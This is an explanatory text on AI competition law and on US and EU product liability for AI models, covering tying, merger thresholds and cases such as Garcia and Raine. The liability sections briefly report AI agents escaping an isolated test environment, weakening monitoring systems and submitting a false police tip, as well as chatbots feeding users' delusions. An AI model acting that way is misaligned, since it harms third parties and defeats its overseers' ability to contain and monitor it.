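A company ties two products when it supplies one only to customers who also take the other. Google let phone makers install its Android app store only if they also installed Google Search and its Chrome browser. The European Commission fined Google in 2018, and in July 2026 the Court of Justice rejected the company's final appeal and confirmed a fine of €4.1 billion, as Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reported. A phone maker that had to install Google's Gemini assistant to get the app store would have a very similar complaint.

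Italy's competition authority has applied the same idea to Meta, which built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. In November 2025 the authority widened its investigation of the company to cover WhatsApp's terms for rival assistants, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.

#### Refusal of access

Companies can usually choose whom they deal with. The US Supreme Court has allowed only narrow exceptions, mainly where a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement with a rival to drive it out of the market. EU law is stricter with dominant companies. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, the Court of Justice held that Google's refusal to accept another company's app could be an abuse even if access was not indispensable to that company, because Google had built the platform for outside apps.

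The Commission's case over WhatsApp follows this reasoning. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would ban general-purpose assistants other than its own. In March 2026 it readmitted them for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban.

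On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order is an interim measure, a temporary remedy the Commission can impose only when there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Commission had used this power only once before under its current procedural rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

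Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit for ChatGPT, which reached most of its users through its own app and website, but much less for Luzia, a Spanish start-up that found its first users on WhatsApp. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

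The order can last until June 2029 if the main investigation takes that long, and the Commission has not yet made a final finding of abuse. The EU courts could suspend the order during an appeal, as they did in 2001 with an order against the data company IMS Health. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* discusses that precedent.

In the Android Auto judgment, the Court also accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would endanger the security of its platform. By extension, a dominant developer might justify refusing unvetted customers access to a model with strong hacking capabilities. It would have trouble defending that policy if it waived the checks for its own subsidiaries.

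#### Default placement

In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, which many people keep. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by those contracts. In 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for search or Gemini, but let it keep paying for placement. Both sides appealed.

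Elon Musk's X Corp and xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, brought a related claim against Apple and OpenAI in Texas in 2025. They objected to an arrangement that made ChatGPT the only outside chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system, and a judge allowed the case to proceed. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that the companies resolved their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 but kept those against OpenAI. The parties did not disclose the terms. The court has since refused to let OpenAI see them because they are not relevant to the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

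SpaceXAI now has to show that the arrangement closed off a substantial part of the chatbot market. That is harder than it was for search, because iPhone owners can install SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok, in a minute, and a large share of ChatGPT's users never access it through Siri. While SpaceXAI accuses OpenAI of stifling competition, subscribers are suing both companies on the same grounds in another court, in *Buist*.

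In Europe, the Digital Markets Act could make some of these cases unnecessary. Once the Commission designates a very large platform, the Act imposes fixed duties on it, and the Commission does not have to prove abuse. The Act covers virtual assistants, but the Commission had not designated any by mid-September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

### Why partnerships can escape merger control

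Merger control lets an authority stop a harmful merger or acquisition before or soon after it happens, without waiting for a company to abuse its market power. It generally applies when one company gains control or significant influence over another. A cloud company can get many of the benefits of buying an AI developer through an investment and contracts that give it neither.

In January 2025 FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they received rights to a share of revenue or profits and, in some cases, to be consulted or to restrict the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

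The staff identified several possible harms. Other developers might find it harder to get computing capacity, and the partners might find it harder to switch cloud providers. The investor might also learn technical and commercial secrets that its competitors could not. The staff did not find that any partnership broke the law. The Clayton Act can apply to partial acquisitions, but an investor that takes non-voting shares or signs a non-exclusive licence may not have to notify the government.

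The UK's merger rules cover more kinds of deals than most countries' rules do. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence" over a company's policy, a lower threshold than control. It has looked at four major AI arrangements and blocked none.

| Arrangement | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft and Inflection** | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of substantial harm to competition |
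| **Amazon and Anthropic** | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| **Google and Anthropic** | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| **Microsoft and OpenAI** | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved to control |

The CMA took 15 months to reach its decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It normally has only four months to act after a deal becomes public, so by 2023 it was far too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019. It could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained control of OpenAI. The case shows that an investor that increases its influence gradually may never give the CMA a clear event to review.

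Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up, and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger because Microsoft had taken over the team and its know-how, even though it bought no shares. Stan reports that the US Justice Department is now examining whether Nvidia structured a similar $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company.

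### Hugging Face, Run:ai and the turnover thresholds

Even an outright purchase can escape review if the target is small by the measure a country uses. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). That implies annual revenue of about $150 million.

American notification rules depend mainly on what the buyer pays. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, and this price is almost 100 times that. The EU's thresholds depend on turnover, which can still be small when a young AI company is worth billions because of its developers and its position. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million in sales within the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide sales are lower than that. An alternative test requires more than €100 million each, along with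 sales in several member states, so Hugging Face could meet it only if most of its customers were European.

The Commission used to invite national authorities to refer such deals to it, even when those authorities had no power to review the deals themselves. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ended that practice in a case about Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. Seven countries then withdrew their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

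Some countries, including Italy, can call in deals for review even when they fall below the ordinary thresholds. Italy used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips, and referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission cleared it in December 2024, but Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review it. Nvidia argues that such open-ended powers bring back the uncertainty that the Court rejected in *Illumina*. The EU's General Court is due to give judgment on 16 December 2026.

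Nvidia has already completed the Run:ai purchase, so the judgment matters mainly for deals like Hugging Face. If Nvidia loses, a country with a call-in power could refer that deal to the Commission the same way. If it wins, the Commission would need a referral from a country whose ordinary rules cover the purchase. Germany and Austria have thresholds based on the price paid, but they also require the target to have significant activity in the country. Germany's authority concluded that Inflection did not meet this requirement. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a national authority could also challenge a completed purchase as an abuse of dominance, but separating merged companies is much harder than stopping the deal.

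### From a theory of harm to a remedy

Nvidia and Hugging Face sell different things, so the concentration index hardly changes. The concern is that Nvidia could use Hugging Face's platform to disadvantage other chipmakers. A competition authority would consider whether Nvidia had the ability and the incentive to do that.

Nvidia could make models on the platform run best on its own chips, delay support for a rival's chips, or study which developers were experimenting with alternatives. It would be less able to do this if developers could easily move to another site. Open models are easy to copy elsewhere, but developers' habits, discussions and tools are harder to move.

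Nvidia's incentive to favour its own chips is easier to estimate. Its revenue in the year to January 2026 was more than $200 billion. If doing so raised its sales by 0.1%, it would gain over $200 million, more than Hugging Face's entire revenue. Nvidia could therefore profit even if it drove away many of the platform's paying customers. The estimate leaves out any wider damage to Nvidia, which also benefits when developers have a popular place to share models.

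The FTC made a similar case against Nvidia in 2021, when it sued to stop the company from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also used. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Much of Arm's value to the industry came from its neutrality, and TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* describes the same concern about Hugging Face's neutrality.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised to keep Hugging Face open to all models, clouds and computing platforms. An authority could make that promise a binding condition of the deal and also require equal technical support for rival chips, limits on Nvidia's access to data about developers, and an outside monitor. This would preserve any benefits of the deal but require years of supervision. China imposed supply conditions when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox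 in 2020, and in 2025 its regulator accused Nvidia of breaking them. Blocking the Hugging Face purchase would require no monitor, but the US government would have to persuade a judge. It lost a comparable case against AT&T and Time Warner in 2018, partly because the companies had offered their customers arbitration.

### Is concentration in AI a problem?

The White House's view is that it is not. In 2025 David Sacks, then its AI adviser, said that at least five major American companies were building frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place. When Reuters asked about the Hugging Face deal, the Justice Department declined to comment on it but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

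Gail Slater, who led the department's antitrust division until February 2026, was more worried that a company that controlled one technology would go on to control the next. During the Google search case she warned that, without a strong remedy, Google would control much of the internet for the next decade, including AI. Two former chief economists of the division, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) that AI suppliers with market power can charge enough to keep most of the gains from the technology, while the workers it displaces move into less productive jobs. The public could then be worse off even though AI had made the economy more productive.

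Sacks's argument is reasonable for models, where five developers that keep overtaking one another give customers a real choice. It works poorly for the rest of the supply chain, because counting developers doesn't account for the possibility that all five depend on one chipmaker, or that a new developer may have to rent computing power from a company that sells a competing model.

A merger authority considers price, quality and innovation. It would give little weight to an argument about catastrophe, and neither side makes one. Safety matters to the extent that customers value it, so an authority could object if a merger removed the developer that businesses chose for its careful testing. If two developers argued that merging would end a dangerous race between them, the authority would treat the loss of competition as the harm.

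The gap is clearest when the buyer has no AI business. Suppose a billionaire buys one of the five developers and closes its safety team. The index stays at 2,000 and no competitor disappears, so the competition authority has almost no ground to intervene. The UK government could review the purchase under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers to notify it of many acquisitions in AI. The American equivalent, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, can review the purchase only if the billionaire is foreign.

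## Bringing or defending a US product liability claim over an AI model

A competition authority can do little about a new owner who closes a developer's safety team, but people later injured by the developer's model can sue for damages. US rules vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the model or app is a product, that it had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, and then overcome the developer's defences.

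Most plaintiffs plead both strict liability and negligence for the same injury. The jury judges the product under strict liability and the company's conduct under negligence, where the company pays only if it owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2025, allege design defects and missing warnings on both grounds.

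Negligence also covers what a company does before it sells anything. If an agent escapes from a test and damages a stranger's computers, there may be no product on the market to support a strict liability claim, but the stranger can still argue that the company ran the test carelessly.

Early rulings are easy to overinterpret. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the law would then allow the claim. On summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for one side. A case has to survive both before a jury decides whether the company is liable.

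### Is a chatbot a product?

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided a motion to dismiss. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, in April 2023. The app was then rated for ages 12 and up. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and believed he was in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last messages to the chatbot.

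Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Strict liability developed around physical goods such as cars and water heaters, and courts have generally refused to extend it to ideas, words or images. The judge therefore treated the app as a product only where the mother's claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, the lack of tools for reporting problems, and chatbots that stuttered and appeared to type like people. Her claims could not rest on the ideas in the conversations, but the judge accepted that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

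The title of Morrison Foerster's note, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is broader than the *Garcia* ruling. The line between design and expression is also much harder to draw inside a language model than in the software around it. An age check is plainly a design feature. A tendency to agree with whatever the user believes results from training, so it is arguably a design feature too, but users encounter it only as words. Plaintiffs will describe that tendency as design and developers will describe it as expression, and *Garcia* does not settle which is right.

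A plaintiff who cannot show that an AI model is a product may still have a negligence claim. In 2023 a California judge held that social media platforms were not products, but she let negligence claims against the companies that run them go ahead.

### Reaching the company that built the model

Many people use a frontier model through another company's app, so an injured user may want to sue the model's developer as well as the app's maker. In *Garcia*, the mother sued Google as well as Character Technologies. She alleged that Character Technologies' founders had built the underlying technology at Google, which declined to release it on safety grounds. Google later supplied the start-up with computing power. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired the founders, in a deal much like Microsoft's with Inflection.

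The judge let two theories against Google proceed. A company that supplies a component can be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating that component into the final product and the integration caused the defect. A company can also be liable for aiding and abetting if it actually knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. According to the complaint, Google had researched the dangers of its models internally and had tailored computing services to Character Technologies. The judge contrasted those services with Twitter's, which the Supreme Court had considered in a 2023 case about terrorists who used the site as anyone else did.

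A developer that sells thousands of businesses the same online access to a model therefore has a better defence than one that tunes a model for a single companion app. The defence would be weaker if the developer's own staff had warned that the model was unsafe for the customer's purpose.

### Finding the defect and a safer design

Product law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, like a car that leaves the factory with a loose bolt. This category rarely applies to AI because every user of a model normally gets the same weights. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that the company knew or should have known about. Most of the argument is about the third kind, design defects.

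Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. California allows either test, and under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

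Some alternatives are easy to identify, such as verifying ages, alerting parents or ending a conversation about self-harm. A change to the model is harder to assess because it affects every other conversation. Imagine a filter that catches 90% of dangerous conversations but also interrupts 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, then among 10 million conversations:

- 100 are dangerous, and the filter catches 90 of them.
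- It also interrupts about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous one it catches.

A safeguard that interrupts a conversation inconveniences users little if it only shows a helpline number, but it can withhold information they need if it makes the model refuse to tell a nurse about overdoses. A jury may find a competitor's model more persuasive than either side's expert. If that model was equally useful and handled the same conversation safely, the developer would have trouble arguing that a safer design was impractical. Safety research that developers share will make this kind of evidence more common.

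A developer's later improvements can also be evidence against it. OpenAI, for example, has added parental controls since the Raines sued. California bars plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove negligence, but allows it as evidence of a design defect in a strict liability claim.

### Did the model cause the harm?

The plaintiff must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defect. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, and a company can point to an earlier illness or other influences. In a warning case, the plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Sewell Setzer's mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of its dangers, and the judge found that allegation sufficient at that stage.

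Causation is particularly difficult to prove when a model helps someone who was already trying to do harm. Civil courts decide whether a fact is more likely than not to be true. If a model raised a terrorist group's chance of producing a dangerous virus by half, from 4% to 6%, and the group succeeded, the chance that the model made the difference would be 2 ÷ 6, or about 33%. The victims would lose on these figures. If the model had raised the chance from 4% to 9%, the figure would be 5 ÷ 9, or about 56%, and the developer could owe the full damages. Some courts apply a looser test, whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm, which would help the victims. Evidence about the particular attack, such as logs of the group's conversations with the model, would matter more than averages.

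### Misuse and contract terms

OpenAI's response to the Raines' lawsuit shows how a developer might combine several defences. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company attributed Adam's death to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. According to AllMind AI's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also cited its rules on age and self-harm and clauses limiting its liability, and said ChatGPT had offered him crisis resources more than 100 times.

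Misuse is a weak defence if the company could have foreseen it. A carmaker has to expect crashes, and a company that trains its chatbot to respond to suicidal users clearly expects that some users will be suicidal. The chatbot's crisis messages may help OpenAI show that it took care, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger and continued the conversation.

Contract terms protect a developer better against claims by its business customers than against claims by injured people. California courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict liability for physical injury. Minors can often disaffirm contracts they have signed, and bystanders have not agreed to any terms.

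### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment may be developers' most important defence, because it could defeat negligence claims as well as strict liability claims. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which posts to remove.

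*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, since readers can have a right to receive information whatever its origin. But some cases could still proceed even if the output counted as speech. A missing age check is not expression, and in 1997 a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers.

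An older case suggests where courts might draw the line between ideas and products. In 1991 another appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate a poisonous one. The court would not treat the ideas in a book as a product, but it distinguished earlier decisions that had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot that describes mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, while an agent that takes over a company's computers is closer to the chart, and its developer has a weaker argument that it is a speaker.

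Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection suits a website that hosts users' comments better than a chatbot that composes its own answers, though a developer has a stronger argument when its model only quotes another site. OpenAI raised Section 230 in *Raine*, but Character Technologies did not rely on it in the motion that the *Garcia* judge decided. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. Judge Carolyn Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026) refused to throw out a young user's claims against Meta on this ground before trial, even though social media companies do host other people's content.

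### What the courts have decided so far

| Case | Latest notable decision | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| ***Garcia v. Character Technologies*** | Motion to dismiss, May 2025 | Most claims could proceed; the company later settled |
| ***Raine v. OpenAI*** | Coordination order, February 2026 | One California court handles it with similar cases |
| ***Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*** | Refusal to pause or dismiss, April 2026 | A federal case can run beside a related state case |
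| ***Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*** | Temporary order, April 2026 | OpenAI had to keep an alleged stalker's account locked |
| ***Walters v. OpenAI*** | Summary judgment, May 2025 | OpenAI was not liable for defamation |

None of these decisions found a developer liable for an injury. Stan reports that Character AI settled, which leaves the *Garcia* ruling as one trial judge's view of a set of allegations. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like this might give plaintiffs "false hope".

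*Raine* is now part of a coordinated proceeding of twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. Lawyers filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

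The 2026 rulings against OpenAI concern procedure and urgent protection. *Lyons* arose from the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case focuses on his mother's death and the federal case on his. OpenAI asked the federal judge to defer to the state court. Courthouse News reported that he refused and accused the company of misstating the law, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

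*Walters* went further, and OpenAI won. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was a party to a lawsuit. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge ended the case without a trial. Defamation has its own rules, but part of her reasoning matters for negligence claims. The host had not shown which reasonable precaution OpenAI failed to take, and the judge would not treat releasing an error-prone chatbot as careless in itself.

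State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The ten counts include two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly arguing that OpenAI had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

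### What must a developer foresee?

In negligence, a company is liable only for risks it could reasonably have foreseen. The *Garcia* judge applied a Florida rule under which a duty arises when someone creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harm and can control it. The company can be liable even if it could not have foreseen the exact sequence of events, just as a builder who leaves a crane unsecured can be liable even if nobody could have predicted which window it would hit.

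Foreseeability matters for agents because they can achieve a goal in ways their developers never considered. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state officials complained that OpenAI had failed to check that its test environment was isolated before an agent escaped from it through a software flaw. The general risk was foreseeable even if OpenAI could show that nobody had anticipated that particular route, because a company builds an isolated environment in case an agent might try to leave. The harder questions are how much checking was reasonable and what damage the escape caused.

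Each disclosed incident makes similar ones easier to foresee. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia and tried to apply for visas on a government website. OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A developer whose agent does something similar next year will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

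An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Employers are automatically liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, but that rule assumes a human employee, and a victim would need to persuade a court to extend it to AI agents. The victim could also invoke the strict liability that applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which can cause harm despite all reasonable care. Courts rarely apply that category, and a developer would reply that millions of people use agents safely every day.

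### How much testing does reasonable care require?

The best-known test for carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

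Suppose a developer could remove a 0.1% chance of $50 billion in harm by running a $20 million test before releasing a model.

- The expected harm avoided is 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million.
- The test costs $20 million, which is less, so reasonable care requires it.

The test is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the harm by at least 0.04 percentage points. If it lowered the chance by only 0.03 points, the benefit would be $15 million and the developer could skip it. That difference could easily decide a trial, and neither side would have much evidence about it, because insurers have records of lost barges but not of AI catastrophes. Juries seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but the experts would be arguing about the numbers in the formula.

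The burden can also include delay. If the test postponed the release by a month and cost the developer $100 million in sales, the total burden would be $120 million and the test would no longer seem worthwhile. An economist would object that society lost very little if customers bought a rival's model during that month, and a jury might accept either calculation.

A developer that skips a safety test cannot count on the defense that its competitors skip it too. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for sailing without working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Technical standards can still be evidence of reasonable care.

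### Where liability fails in a catastrophe

The Hand formula shows what the law requires, but a company's incentives depend on what it expects to pay. If the developer in the example has assets of $10 billion, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount. Its expected cost is then 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million, so it saves money by skipping a test that the law requires. The largest developers could survive a $50 billion claim, but the damages from a worse disaster could exceed their assets too. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no company has enough assets to cover harm on that scale.

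Even a developer that can pay damages may expect to escape liability. If the victims had only a one in four chance of proving their case, the developer's expected cost would fall from $50 million to $12.5 million, again less than the cost of the test.

Criminal misuse of a model makes a plaintiff's case harder to prove, because courts often treat a crime as the criminal's responsibility alone unless the defendant had particular reason to expect it. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues in a motion that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

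The alleged stalking victim in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) pleads negligent entrustment, a theory plaintiffs normally use against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. She obtained a temporary order that keeps the alleged stalker's account blocked, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A developer can block an account when it runs the model itself. A developer that has published its weights cannot block anyone from using the model, so a claim against it would have to show that publishing them was careless.

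Courts are also reluctant to award tort damages for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of families from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. California's highest court ruled against them in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a day, most of the shops that lost sales would have the same difficulty recovering their losses.

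Lawsuits are also slow. The first major ruling in *Garcia* came 15 months after Sewell Setzer's death, while developers may release several models in a year. Executives who expect to leave long before a verdict have less reason to delay a launch, and a disaster on the scale Anthropic describes might leave nobody to sue.

### Insurance and punitive damages

One response is to require developers to insure against harm they could not pay for. A policy covering the full $50 billion would cost at least $50 million a year if the risk in the example recurred annually. If the insurer cut the premium in line with the reduced risk for a developer that ran the test, spending $20 million on the test would be worthwhile. US nuclear power works partly this way. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, up to a total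 of roughly $16 billion.

Insurers would have to price a risk with almost no claims history, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Some insurers have already sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The worst disasters could also bankrupt an insurer, so covering them would probably require government backing.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant, in cases that come close to catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into a water company's controls and did $2 million of damage before staff stopped it, the court would also charge the developer for risking a much larger disaster. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money, which it might not after an actual disaster.

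The Supreme Court has made this difficult. In 2003 it said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of actual damages would be constitutional. If actual damages were $2 million, an award of nine times that would be $18 million, less than the test costs. The Court has sometimes allowed a higher ratio when a defendant's conduct could have done the plaintiff much greater harm, but in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case, who would be most of the victims of a catastrophe. Plaintiffs usually also have to prove malice or reckless disregard, and nobody can claim damages for a near miss that injures no one. Larger awards might also make developers less willing to publish incidents like those of October, which show others what can go wrong.

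## Applying the EU's new product liability rules to AI models

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software released from 9 December 2026. A claimant under the directive therefore won't have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, whereas an American plaintiff may have to. The EU claimant must still prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

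Suppose a French company sells a companion chatbot under its own brand, built on a model it licenses from an American developer. Over several months the chatbot encourages a user in Budapest to believe that her neighbours are spying on her. A psychiatrist diagnoses her with a psychotic illness, and she wants compensation for her treatment and lost wages.

### Software or information?

Article 4 treats a chatbot the same whether a user downloads it or uses it through a website. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, count AI systems as software and treat their developers as manufacturers. But they exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the rules.

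The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, when it held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic reaction.

The French company could compare its chatbot's replies to that advice. The comparison is weak, because the newspaper only printed what a columnist had written, while the chatbot's software produced the replies. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. No court has yet ruled on the point.

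### Who has to pay

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it, so the French company is liable even if it knows little about how the model works. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

The model counts as a component of the chatbot, so the American developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the chatbot defective. The user does not have to show that the developer helped to build the chatbot, which is what the mother in *Garcia* alleged about Google. The user can recover the full amount from either company. The companies' licence may determine how they share the cost, but it cannot reduce what she receives.

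The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the French company's instructions. That defence would be strong if the French company had told the model never to contradict a user, but it would fail if the model encouraged delusions in every app that used it. The case is harder if the model is already too agreeable and the instruction makes it worse.

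The French company might also fine-tune the model (train it further on its own data). A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. But if the French company used the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer arguably authorised the change. If so, the developer could not escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after it had supplied the model.

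### Damage and defect

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which the recitals describe as a certified condition that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. A user who was only upset or embarrassed would have no claim. If the user in Budapest has a diagnosis, she can recover the cost of her therapy and her lost wages, but any payment for her suffering depends on national law.

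She must also show that the chatbot was defective. The test is how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect, so it does not matter that she trusted the chatbot more than most people would. Under Article 7, courts must consider the needs of the intended users, and a companion chatbot is likely to attract lonely people, some of them ill. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. OpenAI's argument in *Raine* that the user had broken its rules would therefore be weaker, although a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.

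Courts must also consider any ability a product has to keep learning after release. If the chatbot remembers each conversation and becomes more likely to confirm this user's fears, the company cannot defend it by showing that it behaved well on the first day.

Even so, it is difficult to say how safe a chatbot has to be. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) presents an article in which Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI products frustrate the usual test because they exhibit "behavior" rather than fixed conditions. A court can ask whether a person behaved reasonably, but it cannot hold a product to that standard. If a chatbot with 10 million users fed the delusions of one user in 100,000, it would affect 100 people. Nobody has established whether the public is entitled to expect a lower rate.

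As in an American case, evidence that competing models handle the same conversation safely would help the claimant. It may not be enough, because under the Directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or the manufacturer later improves it.

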